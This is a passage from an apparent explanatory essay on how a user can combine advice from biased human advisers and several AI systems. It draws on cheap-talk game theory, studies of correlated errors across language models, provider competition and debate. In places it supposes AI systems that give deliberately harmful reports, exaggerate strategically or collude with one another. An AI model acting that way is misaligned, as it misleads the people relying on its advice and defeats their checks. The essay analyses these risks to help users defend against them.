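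The probability also applies to the system as a whole, not separately to each answer. If a hospital uses one system for 10,000 patients and α is 0.90, there is a one in ten chance that the system is misaligned for every patient. The average number of bad reports is the same as if each report had its own one in ten chance of being bad, but a hospital that could survive 1,000 scattered mistakes might not survive 10,000 at once, so it may want a narrower trust region than a single doctor would choose.

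### Whether planning for the worst case is too cautious

A misaligned system might produce reports that have nothing to do with the patient. If it does, and α is 0.75, a doctor is right 79.2 percent of the time by believing every report and 78.5 percent of the time by using the trust region. Moving every report a quarter of the way towards 50 percent would be better than either, at 79.7 percent. If the misaligned system instead does as much harm as possible, the doctor is right 68.8 percent of the time by believing every report and 76.7 percent of the time by using the trust region. In this example, the trust region lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point when the misaligned reports are random and raises it by about eight when they are as harmful as possible.

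The protection reduces the doctor's accuracy more if the system is truthful, to 80.2 percent with the trust region, compared with 83.3 percent if she had believed every report. Whether that loss is too large depends on how bad the worst case is. A user who can rule out deliberate harm, perhaps because other people check the system's outputs, should not plan for it.

A trust region is a poor remedy for misalignment that is mild and systematic. If the city's adviser always reports 10 million too much, the city can easily correct every report by subtracting the excess. If it used the trust region for α = 0.75 instead, it would accept inflated figures between 36 and 64 million and cap larger ones at 64 million. Its average loss would be 340, compared with 100 if it delegated without limits.

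The city would do better to delegate with a cap if its adviser is strategic and has a constant bias. Dworczak and Smolin note that communication with such an adviser differs greatly from communication in their model, where moderate reports are exact and only extreme ones lose their meaning.

If the adviser does not react to being corrected, the city can subtract the average error it has measured and then apply the trust region to the corrected figure. The subtraction removes the measured bias, and the trust region limits the harm from anything that did not appear in tests.

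## What several strategic advisers can reveal

Asking a second adviser is another way to check the first. Comparing the advice of two biased advisers can reveal far more than asking either alone, even if both are strategic and know each other's aims. How much more it reveals depends mainly on how their biases compare and on whether one hears the other's advice first.

### Two advisers with opposite biases

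Suppose the city consults two advisers who both know the correct sum. One, the spender, wants the city to spend 10 million more than that, and the other, the saver, wants it to spend 10 million less. The city knows both biases. The advisers report at the same time, and if their figures match, the city spends that amount.

Truth-telling is an equilibrium if neither adviser can gain by lying while the other tells the truth. Whether either can gain depends on what the city does when their figures differ, such as when the spender reports 60 million and the saver reports 50 million.

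- If the correct sum is 50 million, the spender has lied. It favours 60 million, and the truth would have brought 50 million. It gains from the lie if the city spends anything between 50 and 70 million.
- If the correct sum is 60 million, the saver has lied. It favours 50 million, so it gains if the city spends anything between 40 and 60 million.

To deter both lies, the city must spend at most 40 million or at least 70 million. The other rows of this table follow from the general condition in Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*.

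| Spender reports (millions) | Saver reports (millions) | Sums the city must avoid (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | between 30 and 50, and between 60 and 80 |
| 50.1 | 50 | between 30.1 and 70 |
| 60 | 50 | between 40 and 70 |
| 70 | 50 | between 50 and 70 |

In the first row, each adviser's figure goes against its own interest, and the city can safely spend 55 million. The other rows show a more surprising result. When the spender's figure is only slightly higher than the saver's, the city must move about 20 million away from both, further than when the two figures differ by 10 or 20 million.

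Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two advisers with opposite biases can reveal everything only if the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the range of possible sums. In the flood example, biases of up to 25 million in each direction are small enough, whereas a single adviser with a bias of 25 million conveys nothing.

### What the city would have to believe

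The city has not committed to punishing disagreement, so when it hears 60 and 50, it will spend 40 million only if it thinks that is the best sum. It must therefore believe that the correct sum is about 40 million and that both advisers misreported. The usual definition of equilibrium allows this belief because the advisers never disagree when both tell the truth, so their strategies don't determine what the city should conclude if they do disagree. Battaglini called such equilibria "just a theoretical possibility".

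Battaglini tested these equilibria by supposing that each adviser has a small chance of observing a random sum instead of the correct one, without realising it. The advisers then sometimes disagree, and if one reports 60 million and the other 50 million, the most likely explanation is that one of them made a mistake. If both are equally likely to be wrong, the city should spend about 55 million. But 55 million lies inside the range the city has to avoid, so the spender would gain by reporting 60 million when the correct sum is 50 million. Battaglini proved that when the city decides only one quantity, no equilibrium in which both advisers simply report the truth passes this test, however rare the mistakes are. If both biases are large enough, no other fully revealing equilibrium passes it either.

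Frequent small errors cause a different problem. Suppose each adviser's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 million, both report honestly, and the city applies the rule for deterring lies. The spender's figure will be higher about half the time, and in those cases the city will miss the correct sum by nearly 20 million. Its average loss is about 190, compared with 100 if it delegates to either adviser. If the city knew both were honest, it could average the two figures and lose only 0.5.

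A city that committed itself to averaging its strategic advisers' reports would do fairly well, even though the advisers would not report honestly. If the correct sum is 80 million, the spender reports the maximum of 100 million, the saver reports 40 million, and the city spends 70 million, which is what the saver wanted. If the correct sum is 20 million, the saver reports zero, the spender reports 60 million, and the city spends 30 million, which is what the spender wanted. Between 40 and 60 million, the spender reports 100 million, the saver reports zero, and the city spends 50 million. The average loss is 87, the same as from delegating to one of them with the best cap, and small errors in what the advisers know barely change it. The city has to commit itself because it could work out from reports of 100 and 40 million that the correct sum is 80 million, and if it acted on this, the saver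 would report something else.

### Advisers biased in the same direction

Now suppose that one adviser wants 10 million more than the correct sum and the other wants 20 million more. If they report at the same time, the city can believe the lower figure. If only one adviser exaggerates, the city still uses the other's correct figure, and an adviser that understates the sum gets less spending, which neither wants. So telling the truth is an equilibrium, however large the biases are.

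Small errors do little harm when the city believes the lower figure, because the lower of two nearly correct figures is also nearly correct. Ambrus and Takahashi call this property diagonal continuity, meaning that as the two advisers' observations approach the same state, the decision approaches the right one for that state. The equilibrium with the spender and the saver lacks this property. But believing the lower figure still fails Battaglini's test. If either adviser may have made a rare mistake, the city should respond to reports of 60 and 70 million by spending about 65 million, and an adviser then gains by exaggerating while the other tells the truth.

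The two advisers could also collude by agreeing to add 10 million to every figure. One would then get exactly the sum it favours, the other would get a sum 10 million closer to its favourite, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. A spender and a saver could not make such a deal, because any sum that one of them prefers to the correct sum is worse for the other.

### When the second adviser hears the first

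Like-minded advisers can mislead the city without meeting if one speaks after the other. Suppose the correct sum is 40 million and the first adviser reports 50 million. The second adviser also wants more than 40 million, so it has no reason to give a lower figure and reports 50 million too.

Krishna and Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), analysed advisers who speak in turn and found that they never reveal everything they know. When both advisers are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker never does better by consulting both than by consulting the less biased one alone. In the flood example, the city can reduce its loss to 308 by asking the less biased adviser alone, and asking the other as well would not reduce it further. When the advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps.

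In a version with the spender and the saver, the saver's right to object can discourage the spender from exaggerating. The spender reports first, and the city spends that amount unless the saver objects. If the saver objects, the city spends the sum the saver names, which must be at least 20 million below the spender's figure. Suppose the correct sum is 60 million and the saver favours 50 million. If the spender reports 60 million, the saver gains nothing by objecting, because the highest sum it could name is 40 million, which is just as far from 50 million. If the spender reports 65 million, the saver objects and names 45 million, which leaves the spender worse off than the truth would have.

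This threat fails when the correct sum is below 20 million, because the city cannot spend less than zero. The spender can then say only that the sum is below 20 million, and the city spends 10 million. The city's average loss is about 7. But this equilibrium is fragile because the city must believe an objection that should never occur. If the saver's honest estimate is even slightly lower than the spender's, the saver will object and spending will fall by about 20 million.

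Krishna and Morgan also found that an extended debate in which the advisers can rebut each other may reveal the whole truth. Ambrus and Takahashi argue that further rounds can help by making the result of a lie unpredictable, which deters advisers who dislike large errors. They show that this advantage disappears when the range of states is limited and the biases are very large.

In *Sequential Communication*, Evans and Reiche study a choice among three decisions, with advice from one biased and one unbiased expert. In their model, the decision-maker always does best by having the experts speak publicly and in turn. Who should go first depends on how likely each expert thinks a conflict of interest is, given that one is possible. The decision-maker may even prefer to replace the unbiased expert with a second biased one.

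A user can put the same question to two AI systems separately, or show the second system the first one's answer. Asking them separately is better if she suspects that both are biased in the same direction, because a second system that has been shown the first answer can leave an exaggeration uncorrected.

### Decisions with two parts

The city has trouble interpreting a disagreement partly because it asks both advisers for the same number. Suppose it must decide how much to spend on flood walls and how much on drainage, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors in the two amounts. One adviser agrees with the city about walls but wants to spend 10 million too much on drainage. The other agrees about drainage but wants to spend 10 million too much on walls. The city can take the figure for walls from the first adviser and the figure for drainage from the second. Neither adviser then influences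 the amount it is biased about, so neither has a reason to misreport.

Battaglini showed that the same method works for almost any pair of biases if the city divides the problem in the right way. Suppose adviser A wants 10 million more for both items, while adviser B wants 10 million more for walls and 10 million less for drainage. Both are biased about each item, but A agrees with the city about the *difference* between the two amounts, and B agrees about their *total*. If the correct amounts are 40 million for walls and 30 million for drainage, A reports a difference of 10 million, B reports a total of 70 million, and the city can work out both amounts.

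Once B has fixed the total at 70 million, A can only move money between walls and drainage. A would most like 50 million for walls and 40 million for drainage. The split of 70 million closest to that is 40 million for walls and 30 million for drainage, so A has no reason to lie. The same reasoning applies to B.

Battaglini (2002) concludes that when a decision has two or more dimensions, advisers can generally reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. The exception is when two advisers' biases lie along the same line, for example if A wanted 10 million more for both items and B wanted 10 million less for both.

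This equilibrium also avoids the objection about implausible beliefs. Any difference is compatible with any total, at least when the amounts have no limits, so the two reports never contradict each other and the city never has to decide who lied. If the difference A reports is wrong by 1 million, the city's spending on each item is wrong by only half a million.

Both advisers still do best by telling the truth even if they are always slightly wrong. With squared losses, A's best report is its own best estimate of the difference, whatever error B has made in the total. Suppose each adviser's estimates of the two amounts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 million, and the city has no useful information of its own. The error in the city's spending on each item then also has a standard deviation of 1 million. The city loses some accuracy because it cannot average the two advisers'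 estimates of the same quantity, but it avoids the sudden swings of the example with one sum.

Collusion is harder too, although A and B both want more spent on walls. Both would prefer 45 million for walls and 30 million for drainage to the correct amounts. To get this, B would have to report a total of 75 million and A a difference of 15 million. But if B reports 75 million, A does best to report the true difference of 10 million, which moves the result towards the split A likes best. Battaglini proved that with squared losses, no agreement that is better for the two advisers than telling the truth can hold unless something binds them to it. Two AI systems that a single provider has trained to pursue a joint aim would be different, because neither would have a separate interest in breaking the agreement.

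The advisers do not need to fully know each other's aims, but the city must know the direction of each bias. If B wanted 10 million more for walls but only 5 million less for drainage, B would no longer agree with the city about the total.

### When budgets have limits

Ambrus and Takahashi pointed out that real decisions usually have limits, which again make some combinations of reports impossible. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst favours education and a right-wing analyst favours the military. Battaglini's method would take the military figure from the left-wing analyst and the education figure from the right-wing one.

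Suppose the right division is 60 percent for education, 30 percent for the military and 10 percent for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 80 percent, the two reports add up to 110 percent of the budget. If the policymaker responded by giving the military more than 30 percent, the right-wing analyst might gain by naming an impossible figure. She could deter this by giving everything to healthcare whenever the reports conflict, since neither analyst prefers that to the right division. But she would do that only if she believed healthcare needed the entire budget, which neither report suggests.

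When biases are very large, full revelation depends on whether an outcome like this is bad enough for both advisers, and often none is. Suppose walls and drainage can each receive between 0 and 100 million. If one adviser wants 60 million more for both and another wants even slightly less for walls, no equilibrium reveals everything. When biases are small compared with the range, fully revealing equilibria exist, but many depend on the kind of abrupt punishment that makes the example with one sum fragile. For advisers A and B above, Ambrus and Takahashi's results imply that no fully revealing equilibrium has diagonal continuity under these spending limits, even if both biases were a hundredth of the size.

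Advice can be useful even when it cannot reveal everything. Ambrus and Takahashi prove under mild conditions that, if a decision has at least two dimensions and the advisers' biases are not exactly opposed, some equilibrium has diagonal continuity and leaves the decision-maker better off than with no advice, however large the biases are.

*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for two fully informed advisers with opposed interests who face a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. The decision-maker chooses between two options, such as accepting or rejecting a flood barrier. Fully revealing equilibria exist, but Vaccari rejects them because they depend on abrupt changes in belief that serve only to discourage lies. These equilibria fail both a version of Battaglini's test and a requirement called unprejudiced beliefs, which means roughly that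 someone who hears contradictory reports should not assume both advisers lied if one liar would explain the contradiction.

In the remaining equilibria, each adviser sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lies, but both always tell the truth when one option is much better. In almost every state, the decision-maker has some chance of learning the state exactly. If the advisers are evenly matched and their recommendations conflict, she follows the one whose report is more extreme. Competition between the advisers improves her information, but she still sometimes makes the wrong choice.

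### Laboratory tests with two advisers

All these results assume that the decision-maker knows how to combine the reports. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested whether people do. Participants played either one of two experts or the decision-maker. Each of two issues was represented by a circle with one correct point. Both experts knew the correct points, and each recommended a point on each circle. The decision-maker knew how far and in which direction each expert's ideal differed from her own, and then picked one of 129,600 equally likely combinations. Because circles have no ends, the experts could not send recommendations that implied an impossible state.

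The three versions of the game differed only in the direction of the experts' biases. In the simplest, each expert was biased on one issue and shared the decision-maker's aim on the other, like the advisers who were each impartial about either walls or drainage. Just under a quarter of decision-makers' choices were exactly right, and many more were close. Random guesses would almost never be exactly right. Most decision-makers and experts also used strategies that were best replies to each other.

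In the other two versions, Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases, so the decision-maker had to compare the recommendations across both issues, as the city does when it takes a difference from A and a total from B. Full revelation no longer occurred, and decision-makers extracted less information with partial rotation than in the simplest version, and less still with complete rotation.

In all three versions, most experts exaggerated the true state in the direction of their own interest, and a decision-maker who understood the pattern could have worked backwards to the truth. But decision-makers treated the two issues as unrelated. When the experts were biased in opposite directions on an issue, decision-makers averaged the recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased expert. When both were biased in the same direction, decision-makers often took the recommendation that seemed less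 exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount.

The flood example shows how these habits can lead the city to spend the wrong amounts. Suppose the correct amounts are again 40 million for walls and 30 million for drainage. A exaggerates each item by 20 million and reports 60 million and 50 million. B moves 15 million from drainage to walls and reports 55 million and 15 million. A's report still has the correct difference of 10 million, and B's still has the correct total of 70 million, so the city could combine them to find the exact amounts. A city that treated the items separately might instead take the lower figure for walls, subtract 10 million and spend 45 million, then average the figures for drainage and spend 32.5 million. Each step is sensible on its own, but together they waste information the city already has.

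Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested the problem of impossible reports. As Vespa and Wilson describe the experiment, the baseline resembled the simplest version above, and its results were consistent with full revelation. The main treatments changed which states and messages were available. In some of them, an expert could send a message that, combined with the other expert's, implied an impossible state, and the experts' advice revealed significantly less. This fits Ambrus and Takahashi's argument that limits on the possible states matter even when there are several dimensions.

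Real decision-makers therefore seem to get the available information when it is obvious which adviser to trust on which issue, and to miss much of it otherwise. Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever controls the terms of the discussion should frame the issues so that each expert is impartial about one of them. In the flood example, the city would ask A only for the difference and B only for the total, instead of asking each for a complete budget. Participants in the experiment knew the advisers' exact biases, but a user of AI systems would first have to measure them. The user would need to look at each system's errors on walls and drainage together, because the average error for each item separately would not show which combination of the two the system reports accurately.

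## Sending a high-stakes question to several AI systems

A user may benefit from putting an important question to several AI systems, even without having measured each system's bias. If the systems make different mistakes, a vote or an average will remove some of those mistakes. If their biases point in different directions, they may cancel out. If providers know that users compare systems, competition may push them to be more helpful.

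### Averaging out errors

Suppose three systems answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2 percent of the time.

The improvement comes entirely from unanimous answers, which occur 73 percent of the time and are wrong about once in 700 cases. When the systems split two to one, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, the same rate as a single system. This is because the dissenting answer offsets one of the other two.

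Now suppose the three systems behave like one system on 39 percent of questions, giving the same answer whether right or wrong, and make independent errors on the rest. The majority is then right 94.4 percent of the time, and about one in 21 unanimous answers is wrong.

Numerical estimates follow a similar rule. If *n* estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

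σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If five estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, their average has 68 percent of the variance of a single estimate (0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68). Adding more estimates can't reduce this below 60 percent, and averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the estimates share.

The table applies this to the flood example. Each system's error has a standard deviation of 5 million, and in the last column every system also reports 10 million too much.

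| Systems averaged | Loss if errors are independent | Loss if errors have correlation 0.6 | Loss with correlation 0.6 and a shared bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 20 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 | 117 |
| No limit | 0 | 15 | 115 |

Correcting one system's figure for a known bias reduces the loss to 25, while averaging five uncorrected figures reduces it only to 117. Averaging works much better when the systems' biases differ. If two systems report 10 million too much and two report 10 million too little, the biases cancel. But this fails if the systems react to the averaging, as the strategic spender and saver did.

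### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

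Using models from different companies helped only modestly. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

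These percentages are not correlations, and they leave out how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also accounts for this. Among all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much shared errors reduce the benefit of asking several models. Nine models from seven families did tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Dividing 9 by 1 + 8 × 0.39 gives about 2.2, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would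 be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72 percent of the time on this task, while Kohli calculated that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The dataset includes many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may come from models consistently reading ambiguous sentences differently from most people.

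In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with more recent models. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

| Questions | Models | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
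| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other texts | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two hypotheses fits better? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus does not make answers more reliable, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. The average model was right 74.6 percent of the time, so a user who picked one at random would, on average, have done about ten percentage points worse than the majority. The best model beat the majority, partly because several weak models had a vote, but a user can choose the best model only if she knows which one it is. Voting is therefore useful mainly as protection against choosing a bad system.

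The paper also reports that on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and takes this as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. The figure does not show this, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7 percent of the time.

Asking one system the same question repeatedly provides even less protection. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. On 77 percent of the questions in a graduate-level multiple-choice set, the largest of these models gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. Its usual answer was wrong on 48 percent of those questions. Newer models answer such questions better than this one, which dates from 2025, but repetition still cannot remove an error that a system makes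 every time.

### Competition between providers with different aims

Voting and averaging treat the systems' behaviour as fixed. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition could change that behaviour enough for a user to do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system, even though none is available.

The main condition is that the user's aims lie in the convex hull of the providers' aims. This means that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs equals the user's payoff for every action and state, apart from a constant. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the match is only approximate, ε is the largest remaining gap.

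Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies each make one drug. Each company's system values the patient's health as the doctor does, on a scale from 0 to 100, but adds 30 points if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. The average of the three systems' aims gives every drug the same 10 extra points, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would, although each system alone could mislead her badly.

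The condition can fail even in this favourable case. If the best treatment may be no drug at all, averaging adds 10 points to every drug's score and nothing to the score for no drug. All three companies want the doctor to prescribe something, so their systems share a bias towards drugs, which averaging does not cancel. If one company has no system on the market, averaging the other two companies' systems puts its drug at a disadvantage.

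In the flood example, the condition holds for the spender, who wants 10 million more than the correct sum, and the saver, who wants 10 million less. The average of their losses is always the city's loss plus 100. The condition fails for two advisers who want 10 and 20 million more than the correct sum, because any weighted average of their aims is at least 10 million too high.

### What Collina and colleagues prove

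In the model, each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system will respond to anything the user might say. The user knows these rules and uses the systems as well as she can. Every provider cares about the action she takes, whether or not its own system influenced her.

In the simplest result, the user can talk to all the systems. If a single aligned system could lead her to the best action, her payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get with that system.

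The proof starts by supposing that the spender's and the saver's systems left the city with a loss that full honesty would have avoided. A weighted average of the two providers' losses equals the city's loss plus a constant, so full honesty would lower that average and at least one provider's loss. That provider would make its system honest, and the city would follow that system. An outcome with an avoidable loss therefore cannot be an equilibrium. The city does not need to know the weights in the average.

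Another result covers a user who behaves less strategically. She tells each system the payoff she currently expects from each action, then picks better actions more often than worse ones, though not always the best. Her payoff is still close to the best possible if the conversations are long enough and if her information and the systems' information partly substitute for each other. But with two actions, the proof needs about 60 trillion exchanges to guarantee, with 90 percent probability, that her estimates are within a tenth of the payoff range, though real conversations might need far fewer.

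The third result needs no assumption about the information. The user evaluates every system, then uses only the one that gives her the highest average payoff. In every equilibrium, her average payoff is at most 2ε lower than it would be with an aligned system. If it were any lower, some provider would prefer to win her over with a more helpful system.

All three results depend on providers responding to each other, as a courtroom example shows. A judge wants the right verdict for a defendant who is guilty with probability two-thirds. The prosecutor gains from convictions and the defence lawyer from acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor's best strategy is to call every defendant guilty, since the judge would convict without further information. The defence lawyer's best strategy is to call every innocent defendant innocent, along with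 half the guilty ones. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, the same as if she had ignored both and convicted everybody. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would gain by revealing who was guilty.

The benefit that Collina and colleagues describe therefore requires both that the systems consulted have opposed aims and that their providers adjust them to the competition.

### What they simulate

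Collina and colleagues also tested how easily the convex-hull condition might hold. In one test, a language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while playing an ordinary person whose judgements the other systems should match. The researchers rephrased its instructions in 100 ways to create imperfect copies. The best weighted combination of the copies had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single copy's.

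A second test measured how well simulated viewers predicted the average rating that real viewers gave to films in the MovieLens dataset. The best weighted combination of 100 simulated viewers reduced the error by 71 percent, or by 75 percent if the weights did not have to add up to 1. But the plain average did worse than the best single simulated viewer. A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again came closer to individual people's answers than any single model did.

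These tests show that a well-aligned combination often exists. A user who gives the systems equal weight may not find it, because the researchers fitted the weights to the preferences they were trying to match. The theorems also depend on the largest gap, while the tests measured the average squared gap, so a combination that does well on average could still fail on the decision that matters. On ETHICS, the same model simulated both the person and all the copies, so the test could not reveal that model's own bias.

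The last set of simulations was a search for equilibria in small markets of up to six providers, where the user chose one system and received one message. Her payoff was usually above the theoretical limit, sometimes exactly at it, and never below it. In most cases, going from one provider to two helped her considerably.

One of these markets also shows how a shared bias can survive competition. It used MovieLens ratings, with six providers that each represented the fans of one genre. Viewers overall rated *Star Wars* above *The Matrix*, 0.85 to 0.84. Five of the six groups of fans preferred *The Matrix* and the sixth rated the two equally, so no weighted average of their ratings could put *Star Wars* first. The difference hardly matters for films, but providers could also share a preference on a more serious question.

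### If a provider can change its system

The proofs assume that a provider cannot change its conversation rule after the user has seen it. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model is expensive and that its weights stay fixed after release. But a provider can also change the instructions that accompany every conversation, and can do so overnight. A company that tests five systems and signs a contract with the best one may later find that it behaves differently.

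Collina and colleagues acknowledge that models of cheap talk may become more relevant as AI systems retain more between conversations. The results for strategic advisers, in which full honesty often depends on fragile punishments, would then apply. A customer can make the assumption more realistic by contracting for a fixed version of the system with fixed instructions and repeating her tests with questions the provider has not seen.

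The model also leaves out the income a provider earns from use. That income should strengthen competition to be helpful if users choose systems by measured results, but it may strengthen competition to be convincing if they choose by how the answers sound.

### An adviser that expects a second opinion

Competition can also lead an adviser to exaggerate more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser, such as a company's own decision system, whose user may also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser can predict what the assistant will say but does not know whether the user will ask it. The assistant does not adjust its answers strategically, and the user weights each answer by how much she trusts its source.

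Suppose the correct sum for flood defences is 40 million, the adviser wants the city to spend 50 million, and the assistant would report 40 million. The city spends what the adviser recommends if it asks only the adviser, and the average of the two figures if it asks both. The adviser chooses one figure to bring spending as close to 50 million as possible over the two cases.

| Chance that the city asks the assistant | What the adviser reports (millions) | City's average loss | City's loss if the adviser expected no second opinion |
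|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 52 | 90 | 62.5 |
| 67% | 53.3 | 89 | 50 |
| 100% | 60 | 100 | 25 |

When the city always asks the assistant, the adviser reports 60 million, the average is 50 million, and the second opinion makes no difference. The adviser loses most when it is unsure whether the city will ask. In this example, the city also does best when it asks about two-thirds of the time, but even then it gains little.

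The city loses so much because it takes both figures at face value. A city that understood the adviser's incentives would rely on the assistant alone and lose nothing. Liu and Sinchaisri do not test whether real advisers behave this way. The result is theoretical, but it still gives a user some reason not to tell one system that she will consult another, or which one.

### Cross-examination and debate

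A user who has several answers can show each system the others' answers and ask for criticism. This may expose a mistake that a vote would not reveal, such as a calculation that omits a cost. But once a system has seen the other answers, its own is no longer independent, so the user should collect all the answers separately before asking for any criticism.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more formal version, called debate, in 2018. As Collina and colleagues describe it, two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, each aiming only to win, and a person picks the winner. The hope is that honesty will be the best strategy because refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives the debate. Whether debate works therefore depends on how well the person can recognise a refutation.

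A short calculation suggests that a debate between two systems is worth holding only when they disagree. Suppose each system is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, and a person who listens to them argue opposite sides picks the right side 70 percent of the time. If she holds a debate on every question, she will be right 70 percent of the time, which is worse than trusting either system alone. If she holds one only when the systems disagree, and otherwise accepts their shared answer, she will be right 93.6 percent of the time. The systems disagree on 18 percent of questions, and each is right on half of those, so any judge who does better than a coin toss will be right more often than a single system.

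Asking several AI systems helps less when they share errors. Two systems with the same misconception will agree, so the user never has them debate the question, which might have exposed the mistake. For a decision with severe consequences, she could ask one system to argue against the shared answer anyway. She should then check each point in the argument, because a capable system may be able to argue well for a false conclusion.

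An AI system asked to judge which answer is right may share the mistake it is meant to catch. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct.

### Choosing among systems of hidden quality

Before comparing answers, a user has to choose which systems to ask, often without knowing how good they are. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in an experiment. In each round of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them low quality.

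The researchers varied how many systems were bad and what participants could see. Some participants saw no information about the systems' quality, and others saw each system's accuracy score. A third group saw the accuracy score and a score for the quality of each system's data, which indicated how well the system would perform on new cases.

Participants who saw no information about the systems delegated too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. They learned only a little from experience. Accuracy scores helped participants avoid bad systems, though less so when most systems were bad. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The scores did not lead people to delegate more often.

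People delegated too little even when they had full information. Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. They earned about 20 percent less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

Participants could use only one system at a time, so the experiment does not show how people combine several answers. It does suggest that a few clear facts about each system would help a user more than access to a larger number of unfamiliar ones.

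### A procedure for important questions

1. Test the candidates on questions from the same field whose answers are known. With 305 questions, Manrique and colleagues could separate the best model, at 90.5 percent, from the next, at 86.9, but could not reliably rank the three models behind the leader. If one system is clearly best, make it the main adviser. Choose the second for being accurate and for rarely giving the same wrong answers as the first, whichever company makes it. If testing is impossible, ask three capable systems, so that one bad choice does less harm.

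2. Put the question to each system in a new conversation, with the same facts and neutral wording. Leave out the other answers and any mention of a second opinion. Ask for sources and assumptions, because two answers that rely on the same web page are closer to one answer than to two.

3. If the answers are figures, subtract each system's measured average error before averaging them. If one system is much more accurate than the others, give it more weight or use it alone.

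4. If the systems agree, become more confident, but not as confident as independent answers would justify. In Kohli's main test, unanimous answers were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. For a decision that could be ruinous, check the answer against something outside the systems, such as the original document, a measurement or a person with direct knowledge.

5. If they disagree, don't settle the matter by a vote. Find the fact or assumption that separates the answers and check it. Let the systems criticise each other at this stage, and postpone the decision or choose an option that can be reversed if the point remains open.

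6. Compare the cost with the likely gain. In the earlier example with partly shared errors, asking three systems instead of one reduced the chance of a wrong answer from 10 to 5.6 percent. If a mistake would cost $100,000, that is worth about $4,400, far more than the time needed to read two more answers. If a mistake would cost $100, it is worth $4.40 and probably isn't worth the trouble. When figures have errors with a correlation of 0.6, the second system provides half of everything that averaging could ever gain, so after two or three systems the money is usually better spent on an outside check.

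## How people choose between advice and delegation

In experiments, people often keep decisions they would do better to delegate. They also make the opposite mistake, giving too much freedom to someone whose aims differ from theirs or expecting an AI system to choose as they would.

### Managers who keep the decision

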